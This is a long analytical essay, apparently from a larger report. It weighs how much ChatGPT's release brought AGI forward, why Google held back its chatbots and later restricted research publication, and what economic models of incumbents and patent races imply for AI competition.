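Habryka argued that the money ChatGPT attracted would do more than the average dollar to bring AGI closer. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on applying AI does a tenth as much to speed up AGI as a dollar spent directly on AGI research. He thought much of the new money would go directly to AGI research, so he multiplied it by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously, and for the first round of spending to attract more. With these adjustments, he expected ChatGPT to bring AGI forward by closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

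When the analysts' figure of 100 million users came out in early February, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, which would bring it to 12 to 24 weeks if nothing else changed. But the user figure may have been much too high. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison pointed to a report of just over 30 million users after two months, based on two people who knew the numbers, and considered it much more reliable.

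### Christiano's reply

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". Earlier models were mostly tools for programmers, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try. Millions of people then found out how much the models had improved since GPT-3. Christiano argued that they would have found out anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 was released.

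In *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, from about March 2023, Platformer's columnist wrote that if asked the previous November how AI was progressing, he might have shrugged, because few products had lived up to years of hype. The products of the next four months changed his mind. But GPT-4 had finished training before those four months began, so much of what changed that winter was his knowledge of what AI could do.

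Treating investors' money as extra is misleading if they would have learned the same thing a few months later. Christiano proposed asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also suspected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would account for far more investment than had occurred. Investment also depended on whether OpenAI existed, what Google's leaders decided, how well transformers worked and whether Microsoft was willing to pay. If each of these gets credit for a large share, the shares add up to much more than 100%.

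He later corrected part of this objection in Habryka's favour. When many independent causes make a quantity vary, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100². The $10 billion figure was therefore more plausible than it had seemed.

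Once Christiano understood that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Including effects other than investment, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He said he had not thought about it much.

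Christiano thought that even a real delay might not have lasted. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first and then more abruptly once they notice their mistake, which would take back some of the time gained. He also thought that most of the effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones to study, so an early and gradual build-up might be safer than a late and sudden one. Still, he considered it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He disputed the size of the effect, and in particular the claim that the $10 billion would not otherwise have come.

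In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. He did not think that making people recognize AI's importance a week earlier did major harm, because in 2018 so little work on reducing the risk was happening in any given week.

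### What makes the two estimates differ

Neither man explained how he converted a percentage of investment into a number of weeks, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer to Christiano's. If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more spending for a year would add 2% to 5% of a year's progress, or 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. In practice, doubling the money does not double the progress, which is presumably why Christiano said less than a week for a single year.

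The table changes one input at a time. In two of the rows, the money ChatGPT attracted would have come anyway on the day GPT-4 was released, 104 days after ChatGPT. For Christiano, those rows start from his upper limit of one week for a one-year increase.

| Estimate | Input changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, investment only | None | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano, investment only | Each new dollar counts 3–5 times | 3–10 weeks |
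| Christiano, investment only | The money comes only 104 days early | at most 2 days |
| Christiano, investment only | The increase lasts ten years | up to 10 weeks |
| Habryka | None | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka | Each new dollar counts once | about 2–5 weeks |
| Habryka | The money comes only 104 days early | about 2–5 weeks |

The Habryka rows are approximate because his estimate of 8 to 16 weeks included a small chance of a very large effect, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the other inputs. Even so, most of the gap between his estimate and Christiano's comes from what the money would be spent on and how long the increase would last. If Habryka had counted each dollar once, his estimate would have been close to Christiano's one to four weeks.

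Their disagreement over the $10 billion matters little to the estimate. If AI investment in 2023 was only $50 billion, as the sceptical commenter claimed, Habryka's method would attribute $12.5 billion of it to the success of products. ChatGPT's share of 8% to 20% would then be $1 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still 2% to 5% of total investment, so the number of weeks stays the same.

Google's spending in 2023 partly supports both Habryka and Christiano. Bard was a new product built on an old model, so spending on it should count for little as frontier development. Gemini was frontier development, and Habryka's multiplier fits it much better. Spending on AI has also grown very quickly since 2023, which makes assuming only a single year's increase seem too modest. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the growth, and Christiano would expect rapid growth from a technology that kept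 improving.

### Would something else have set off the alarm?

Christiano's argument depends on how easily another event could have replaced ChatGPT. Habryka thought this was harder than it looked. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that among laboratories aiming at advanced AI, only OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had it working. He thought nobody could have made a chatbot safe enough to sell without it.

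A few weeks later, Habryka thought the new Bing had proved his point. Its chatbot, known inside Microsoft as Sydney, had insulted and threatened some of its first users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that this method did not produce a viable product. Christiano suspected that Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney kept repeating itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behavior was not conclusive evidence for either view.

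DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is better evidence against Habryka's claim. DeepMind trained it with human feedback and published a paper on it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Habryka could answer that the idea had spread from the same small group of people, and to some extent it had. Geoffrey Irving, who led the early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, had moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. But by late 2022 the method no longer depended on OpenAI.

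OpenAI seems to have expected another company to release a chatbot first. Willison noted a report that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Anthropic later said that it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. If OpenAI had waited, Anthropic might have waited too, at least for a time, so two companies having the technology ready does not prove that either was about to release it.

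Microsoft was more likely to have gone ahead, because it was already working on the new Bing. Without ChatGPT, the new Bing would probably still have launched in the first half of 2023, and Google's search engine would have faced direct competition from a kind of chatbot the public had not seen before. That supports Christiano on timing, because the alarm would have come only a few months later. It also suggests that the contest between Microsoft and Google would have started without ChatGPT.

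A reader commenting on Critch's post made a similar argument about Google, guessing that it and the other laboratories had been only about six months from releasing chatbots. The reader still thought that OpenAI's releases had probably sped things up overall. The LaMDA trials fit the guess, as does Demis Hassabis's remark to Time magazine in January 2023 that DeepMind might offer Sparrow to a limited group that year. In October 2025, Sundar Pichai said in an interview that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that in late 2022 the chatbot still had too many problems to be a Google product.

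Pichai has an obvious reason to say his company was nearly ready, and Google had been nearly ready for a long time. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built a capable chatbot by 2020 and wanted the public to use it. After managers refused, they left in 2021 and started the chatbot company Character.AI. Six months therefore seems plausible for a restricted release like the one Google had already begun, but rather optimistic for something as open as ChatGPT.

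Even if the guess is correct, it limits how much time the alarm at Google could have saved. Six months from the release of ChatGPT was the end of May 2023, and Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, about ten weeks earlier. Bard did not put Google at the frontier. In May the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #12*, still described the company as playing catch-up while it trained Gemini. Two months after Bard opened to the public, another reader of Critch's post gave Google only an even chance of producing a real competitor to ChatGPT before 2024.

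### Weeks, competitors and fundamentals

Habryka said that, besides the lost weeks, he was most worried about the number of companies at the frontier. He thought that Microsoft and Google were much less careful than the people then running the leading laboratories, and that two organisations so large would be hard to redirect once committed. Christiano partly agreed, and wondered whether more people entering the field mattered more than the change in timing. An extra competitor can affect the others for years, while the estimates in weeks mostly cover the effects of one release.

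A separate online debate in mid-2023 shows how hard it is to measure a competitor's effect. One participant guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) by three to five months, because he thought OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without pressure from Anthropic. Another participant called this "a big leap", because releasing one product three months early doesn't bring every later system forward by three months. OpenAI and the other leading laboratories already had enough money to work at close to full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so many new investors could not have sped them up much in those months.

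That reply leaves open how investors decide. Money and talent may arrive a certain time after the first famous product excites investors, in which case an earlier ChatGPT brings everything forward. Or investors may respond to how capable the best visible system is, in which case the date of ChatGPT hardly matters as long as GPT-4 comes out on the same day. The person replying expected investors to behave somewhere between the two, with revenue playing a large part.

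Christiano himself identified a more general disagreement behind this one. He tends to explain a technology's progress by fundamentals, such as cheaper computing and a growing number of researchers, which would produce much the same result under different leaders. Habryka gives more weight to particular decisions and accidents. The timing of ChatGPT matters much more on his view, because one decision can change what many people do next.

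A reader of Critch's post described two extreme cases. In the first, the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives. Releasing a chatbot early then gives the world more warning and more to study, without changing the final date. In the second, progress depends on a series of discoveries, each building on the last, so a laboratory that makes one early brings forward the later ones. The reader admitted that neither case was real but thought the second was closer to the truth, and guessed that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years.

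The reader's estimate of three to seven years is far longer than Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks partly because they asked different questions. Habryka asked what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the reader asked what would have happened if it had never scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or invested in RLHF. Seven years seems too long, given that Google had invented the transformer and, by April 2022, had trained PaLM, which was much larger than GPT-3. But Google may have built PaLM partly because GPT-3 had worked so well, so PaLM can't show when Google would have trained such a model without OpenAI's example.

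Habryka and Christiano both considered a world without the release of ChatGPT, but one in which Microsoft and Google were still rivals, Microsoft was still OpenAI's partner, and its challenge to Google in search was still unfinished. A counterfactual without the rivalry would have to begin no later than 2019, when Kevin Scott's alarm about Google strengthened Microsoft's case for investing in OpenAI and building the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. Without that investment, frontier development might have been delayed by a year or more if OpenAI could not have found the money elsewhere, or by a few months if Amazon or another investor had stepped in on slightly worse terms.

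## The view that large firms slow frontier development down

Google's behavior before ChatGPT suggests that it would have moved rather slowly without pressure from a rival, and some people conclude that large companies tend to hold AI back. A famous company has more to lose than a start-up if a product goes wrong, and its new product may reduce the profits of an old one. It may also welcome regulation that would ruin a smaller competitor. When it does compete, it may move its researchers from discovery to products and stop publishing their findings.

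Most of the evidence for this view is about release, which is easy to confuse with development. Holding back a product slows frontier development only indirectly. The company gets no revenue or user feedback from it, so managers have a weaker case for buying more chips, and rivals have less cause for alarm.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported a test in which crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, and people averaged 86%. Google still did not offer outsiders a demonstration, which Adiwardana and Luong attributed to the challenges of safety and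 bias.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the researchers who later left Google to start Character.AI, repeatedly asked the company to make their chatbot more widely available. According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they wanted to give outside researchers access, put a demonstration online, and add the chatbot to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay, but he would not promise to release their work.

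Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military. Its staff already had the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, said Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of language models, which Google denied. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed publicly that LaMDA, Meena's successor, was sentient. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May but dropped the idea when his claims began to cause arguments inside the company. People familiar with Google told the Journal that such episodes had made executives wary that a public demonstration could harm its reputation and its search advertising.

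In public, Google's managers mostly talked about safety. Google's *LaMDA* (2021), which announced the chatbot, called minimizing risks such as bias and hateful speech the company's "highest priority". The following January, Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) described its attempt to measure the chatbot's safety as "very early work". In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told O'Brien that it would not be responsible to let people mass-produce text without any controls.

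Managers gave similar reasons after ChatGPT's release, but were more open with their own staff about the company's interests. At a meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", the magazine Entrepreneur reported. He also said that chatbots make things up, giving the example of one that claimed elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. Pichai told the same meeting that Google needed to be "bold and responsible", according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022). Later that month, Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, quoted James Manyika, another senior executive, on the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" of the technology.

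Concern for the public and concern for the company are hard to separate here, and the managers themselves may not have separated them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked on LaMDA at Google, later said that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics". ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* quotes him as saying they thought the chatbot would never be safe and would also "undermine our search business". Suleyman is not a neutral witness, because he had wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business. But the Journal's sources described the same mixture of motives.

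Google trained much larger language models while its managers were refusing to release chatbots, which suggests that their caution slowed release but not development. PaLM, which Google described in April 2022, had about 200 times as many parameters as Meena, which it had described 27 months earlier. Parameter count is only a rough measure of a model's capability, but building a model that large takes deliberate effort.

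Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave better evidence of slow development at Stanford University in December 2025. In Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), he admitted that Google had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". He also said that after publishing the transformer in 2017, Google did not take it very seriously and underinvested in the computing needed to scale it up. Fear explains why the public could not use Meena, but the shortage of computing more directly delayed the models themselves, and Brin blamed that shortage on a failure to see how important the transformer was. The two mistakes may be connected, since managers who don't intend to sell a chatbot have less reason to pay for training a larger one. Brin was speaking casually and with hindsight, though, and did not say how much computing Google should have bought.

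Whether or not Google's caution was justified, it ended within weeks of a visible threat. Google was already responding to ChatGPT while Dean and Manyika were still explaining why it had to be careful. It told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about AI, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA had not become much safer that winter, but Google now had more to lose by waiting because users had an alternative.

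Google's caution therefore seems to have slowed development only while no competitor had a popular product. Even then its effect was limited, because the people it frustrated could leave. Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, a laboratory that by his account raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Someone who thinks large companies slow AI down could reasonably reply that the delay still gave researchers and governments two or three more years before a chatbot became famous. But hardly anyone outside the field knew they had this extra time, so it is doubtful how much they used it.

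### What an AI answer costs, and what search earns

Besides safety, Google had a commercial reason to hesitate. A company that already earns a lot from a product gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would, which economists call the replacement effect. In Google's case, the new product also looked more expensive to run and harder to sell advertising on.

In February 2023, *Search War!*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported an estimate by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that adding ChatGPT's output to Google Search would cost nearly $36 billion a year, or about 65% of the search engine's annual profit. At the two cents per query that analysts were discussing with Microsoft that month, Google would have paid roughly twice as much, which shows how uncertain the cost of one answer was. Both figures assumed that Google would generate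 an answer for every search.

The advertising problem was harder to estimate because it depended on how often people would still click on advertisements after reading a complete answer. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, told Fortune that nobody yet knew the best way to show advertisements in a chatbot. O'Brien wrote that language models had a clear use in Microsoft's office software and less clear benefits for Google. But Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, said that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive to run to be a serious danger to Google Search.

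In October 2024 Pichai told investors that Google had cut the cost of an AI answer in search by more than 90% in 18 months, while doubling the size of the model. The same percentage cut would reduce SemiAnalysis' $36 billion figure to $3.6 billion, less than 2% of Google's search revenue that year. Google has also told investors that searches with AI Overviews earn advertising revenue at about the same rate as searches without them.

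Search revenue also kept growing, from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet's accounts. That is an increase of nearly 40% in three years. Revenue might have grown faster without AI answers, though, and nobody outside Google can check its claim about advertising rates. Newer features may also cost more. AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search that Google opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025, can run many searches to answer one question. Still, the collapse in profit that people feared in 2023 had not happened by the end of 2025.

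The threat to Google's profits was probably one reason the company took until May 2024 to put AI answers in ordinary search results. There is much less evidence that this threat slowed frontier development. Google trained Gemini during those months, and a model in training doesn't reduce search profits until the company uses it in search. Google also had less reason to delay as serving costs fell and revenue held up.

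The search profits that made Google delay a product can also pay for larger models. In May 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint reported that Alphabet had made a net profit of $62.6 billion in the first three months of the year. Anthropic was expecting its first quarterly profit, of $559 million, and OpenAI had yet to report one. OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). If investors lose enthusiasm, OpenAI and Anthropic may have to slow down and train smaller models than they would like, while Google could keep developing frontier models for years.

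### Rules that only large companies can afford

Another argument is that Microsoft and Google might deliberately slow the field by supporting regulation. Complying with a regulation often costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. Suppose a new law requires tests and paperwork that cost each developer $20 million a year. Alphabet, which made a profit of $132 billion in 2025, would spend about 0.015% of that profit on them. A start-up with a $40 million budget would spend half of it. Alphabet might then support the law even though it disliked the tests, because the law would remove future competitors. If the law also made every developer wait for approval, the field would move more slowly.

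In early 2023, some people who worried about AI saw some reason for hope. They thought disruptive products such as ChatGPT and the image generators would alarm the public, and that Microsoft and Google might then join others in asking for strict rules.

For a while, Microsoft supported government licensing of frontier AI. In May 2023 it proposed that the US government should license the development of the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft is one of the few companies that own such data centres, so it would have been in a good position to get the licences. Google disagreed. The next month it told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, coordinated by the national standards agency, instead of creating a new regulator.

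Once legislators proposed specific rules, the companies were less welcoming. In 2024 Google objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would mostly have disadvantaged incumbents, since it burdened the largest developers and spared nearly all start-ups. The governor vetoed it. In March 2025 Google asked the federal government for a national law that would override state AI laws. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were urging the US Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, a proposal that senators rejected by 99 votes to 1.

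Microsoft and Google both signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in the summer of 2025. As it signed, Google complained that the code and the law behind it risked slowing AI development in Europe. This complaint weakens the reading that the companies accepted rules they could easily afford in order to slow the field.

Microsoft's licensing proposal is the best example supporting the theory, but governments did not adopt it. By 2025 both companies were mainly asking for fewer rules in the United States, or for one national set instead of a different set in each state. A large company can want rules that hurt its competitors and still resist any rule that would delay its own next model.

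Even if the companies had got the kind of law the theory describes, the effect on the frontier might have been small. A start-up that can't afford $20 million for compliance can't afford a frontier training run either. Such a law would slow the frontier if it delayed the leaders or stopped a small laboratory from growing into a serious rival. The second possibility matters because OpenAI was once a small laboratory, but the effect would take years to appear.

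### What Google stopped publishing

For most of its history, Google's AI research group worked rather like a university department. It had published nearly 500 studies since 2019 by the time Dean told his staff, in February 2023, to hold off sharing their work outside the company. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces the opening of the Washington Post report that revealed this. Under the new policy, researchers could publish a paper only after Google had the chance to use its findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The article attributes the change partly to Google's concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

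OpenAI had also become more secretive. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away. That is a safety argument, but it also suits a company with a lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which consideration mattered more.

Google's publication rules became stricter again, with more vetting and bureaucracy at Google DeepMind, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 after talking to seven current and former scientists there. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Sherwood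 News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work that showed its own models performing badly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that makes research software for scientists, thought that DeepMind's new research restrictions would hold back the whole field. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her company benefits from free research, but she is probably right that outsiders will learn less.

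How much publication embargoes slow frontier development depends on how often the leading laboratories need each other's ideas. In the most striking case, OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google published the transformer design, and without the paper OpenAI would have had to invent something similar. Microsoft, however, took about six months to copy BERT even with Google's published description. A six-month embargo would have lengthened that delay but would not have been its only cause.

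Brin said at Stanford that he thinks better algorithms have contributed more to AI's progress over the past decade than additional computing, even though data centres get more attention. If he is right, secrecy matters more, because a company that hides a good idea withholds the more valuable input. This affects Google too, which loses whatever OpenAI and Anthropic stop publishing. When all the leading laboratories keep their results secret, each has to repeat the others' experiments, including the failed ones.

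Secrecy is more likely to widen the gap between the leading laboratory and everyone else, especially universities and small companies, than to slow the frontier. The leading laboratory produces the most capable model and has the least to learn from the others. It may even move faster if its researchers spend less time writing papers. Secrecy is also incomplete, because researchers often change employers and take ideas with them. It would still slow the leader indirectly if the leader stopped hurrying once its rivals were further behind.

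### Researchers moved to products, and Google's priorities in 2026

DeepMind also changed what its researchers worked on. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, quotes someone who remembered the early premise as "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money." In 2022 DeepMind was still among the most cited organisations in AI research. Then Google wanted to compete with OpenAI, and DeepMind turned to building Gemini.

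Moving DeepMind scientists to Gemini put more people on frontier development in the short run. A researcher who used to work on protein structures or board games and now trains Google's largest language models is speeding up that development, even if Google made the change for commercial reasons. People who like fundamental research may still regret the move, because those scientists might otherwise have made a discovery that mattered a great deal in the long run.

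DeepMind's founders once tried to make the laboratory independent of Google. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, cited by Axios, Demis Hassabis and Suleyman got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let the laboratory go. An independent DeepMind would have been freer to choose its research, but it would have needed much more money to train models at its current scale. In Fortune (2026), Hassabis welcomed Brin's return to work on Gemini and described a "golden era" of both discovery and fast product launches, though Google's head of AI could be expected to say that the two go together.

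A remark by Pichai in May 2026 fits the idea of diversion better. After Google's annual conference, which concentrated on products, he told journalists that the company was deliberately putting more effort into making AI usable than into cutting-edge innovation for its own sake. Mint paraphrased the remark, so it is unclear how strongly he put it. The newspaper added that Google was not abandoning frontier AI. At the conference, Google had introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it designed to be fast and cheap.

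At the time, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored slightly higher than Google's on most popular benchmarks, according to Mint, so Google's executives had a good reason to play down benchmarks. Google also can't separate cheap models from frontier ones as easily as Pichai's remark suggests. It trained an earlier Flash model to imitate a larger Gemini model, a technique called distillation, which requires a strong large model to copy.

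Mint also reported that Google planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026. Spending that much would be surprising if Google were losing interest in frontier development. However, Google needs much of its computing to run existing models for users, and the figure does not show how much will be used to train new ones.

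## When one firm's move makes another speed up

Google kept its chatbots from the public for almost three years and then gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Its search profits help explain both decisions, because the company initially risked losing some of them if it launched a chatbot and later risked losing some if it didn't. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1960s, mostly by modeling firms that compete for a patent. They define a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it innovated minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A rival can increase that difference by reducing the profit the firm would earn without innovating.

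### Why an incumbent without rivals waits

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new technology would let whoever owned it earn $130 million. If nobody else can invent it, the monopolist gains only $30 million by inventing it, because it already has the other $100 million. An outsider who starts with nothing and takes over the whole market gains $130 million. The outsider therefore has more reason to spend money on research, a difference known as the replacement effect.

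The idea comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to a competitive industry. If the method cuts costs enough, the inventor can set a royalty that brings in as much as a monopolist would earn with it. The monopolist's gain is smaller by the amount of its existing profit, which is $100 million in the example. The monopolist also gains less from a minor cost cut, because it sells fewer units to keep its price high and so saves on fewer units.

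Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own market. He called a temporary monopoly "more nearly competitive than monopolistic" if newcomers could attack it with their own innovations. Google's position in search was probably less secure than that of Arrow's monopolist, because OpenAI had been training language models since 2018. The replacement effect therefore explains Google's caution only while its managers believed that nobody else would soon offer the public a good chatbot.

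The effect can also be weaker for a new product than for a cheaper way of making an old one. A monopolist can sell both the old and new products to different customers, which a newcomer with only the new product can't do. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a firm facing a competitor, if the new product is better than the old one. Google now does something similar by putting AI answers above its ordinary results and keeping the advertisements, though in 2022 it could not know how well that would work.

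### How a threat reverses the comparison

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled what happens when an outsider can also get the new technology. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's 2006 survey of research on competition and innovation, compares their model to an auction in which the firm that spends more on research is certain to win the patent.

Their result holds in a version of the example where the new technology is useful but can't drive the old one out of the market. The monopolist would earn $100 million a year with or without the new technology, so it has no reason to develop it while it has no rivals. If an outsider patented it first, the two firms would compete, prices would fall, and the monopolist would earn $40 million and the outsider $30 million. The monopolist would therefore pay up to $60 million a year to win the patent, while the outsider would pay at most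 $30 million. This pre-emption incentive gives the monopolist, which had no reason to innovate without the threat of a rival, a stronger reason than the outsider has.

The monopolist can bid more because competition lowers the firms' combined profit. Together the two firms would earn $70 million, which is $30 million less than the monopolist earns alone, and their highest bids differ by the same amount. The monopolist loses this advantage if the new technology makes the old one worthless, which economists call a drastic innovation. Then whichever firm wins earns $130 million and the other earns nothing, so both would bid the same amount.

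The table gives annual profits in millions of dollars. In both versions of the example, the threat adds far more to the incumbent's gain than the technology does.

| New technology | Could an outsider get it first? | Incumbent's profit with it | Incumbent's profit without it | Incumbent's gain | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the old one worthless | No | 130 | 100 | 30 | – |
| Makes the old one worthless | Yes | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
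| Competes with the old one | No | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Competes with the old one | Yes | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 |

Gilbert lists several strong assumptions behind the result. The biggest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. The incumbent must also have no existing competitors, and the newcomer must be unable to make a deal with it. Hardly any of these assumptions hold for language models. Google had published the transformer, nobody owned the exclusive right to build a chatbot, and OpenAI's chatbot was already on the market when Google became alarmed.

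By then Google could no longer pre-empt OpenAI, but a company in that position may still gain something by hurrying. Suppose the newcomer in the example enters the market whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent earns $40 million if it has no similar product and, say, $60 million if it quickly offers one. Catching up gains it $20 million, a third of what it would have gained by keeping the newcomer out. By this reasoning, Google had more to gain from moving before ChatGPT's release than after it.

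Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected to Gilbert and Newbery's assumption that firms can't sell patent rights. If they can, an outsider that is better at research always wins the patent race, because the incumbent gains more by buying the result than by producing it less efficiently itself. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI partly resembles such a purchase, since Microsoft paid a more experienced laboratory instead of relying only on its own researchers.

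### When nobody knows who will succeed

Spending the most on research doesn't usually guarantee making the discovery first. Jennifer Reinganum modeled this uncertainty in 1983 by assuming that higher spending only makes a discovery more likely at any moment. She concluded in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, her 1984 reply to Gilbert and Newbery, that the incumbent then invests less than the challenger because of the replacement effect. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, so it loses less than the challenger by waiting.

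A simplified calculation, which leaves out the cost of research, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the new technology would make the old one worthless, and each firm's chance of discovering it is constant, at a rate of 10% a year. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $130 million a year forever is worth $1.3 billion today. Before either firm succeeds, the incumbent's current profits and its chance of winning are together worth about $767 million, while the outsider's chance alone is worth about $433 million. Making the discovery immediately would therefore be worth another $533 million to the incumbent and $867 million to the outsider.

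The incumbent's gain from an immediate discovery depends heavily on the outsider's chances. It would be only $150 million if the outsider could never succeed, but $971 million if the outsider's rate of success were 50% a year instead of 10%. The incumbent's managers act on the rate they believe in, even if they are wrong. One impressive product can persuade them that a laboratory they had thought harmless may soon take their customers, and their reason to hurry may become several times stronger although their own technology hasn't changed.

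Reinganum's conclusion holds for drastic innovations and some others, but it can fail when the old and new technologies are close substitutes. Gilbert notes that it is easy to construct plausible examples of such cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as a possible entrant.

It isn't obvious which economic model suits AI better. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final training error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. For companies that know how to train models at this scale, spending more fairly reliably produces a better AI model, so this part of the work is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's auction. But it was much harder to predict which products people would use and whether anyone would profit from them.

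### Why a firm that is far behind may give up

In these models, either the firm that spends the most is certain to win, or past effort brings a firm no closer to success. In a real race, a company can be ahead or behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies when the company behind keeps competing. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research, and there isn't enough profit for two firms to stay in the race until the end. The firm that started second can never overtake the first in experience. It knows that it will eventually have to quit, so it quits immediately, even if the first firm's head start is tiny.

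This changes if the follower can overtake the leader. It might get lucky in an early stage of the research, or make progress that the leader hears about too late. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrated the effect of late information with a race of a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take one step, take two at more than twice the cost, or drop out. It can't see what its rival is doing until the period ends. If the firms are level and near enough to the finish, both take two steps at a time. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader slows to one step at a time.

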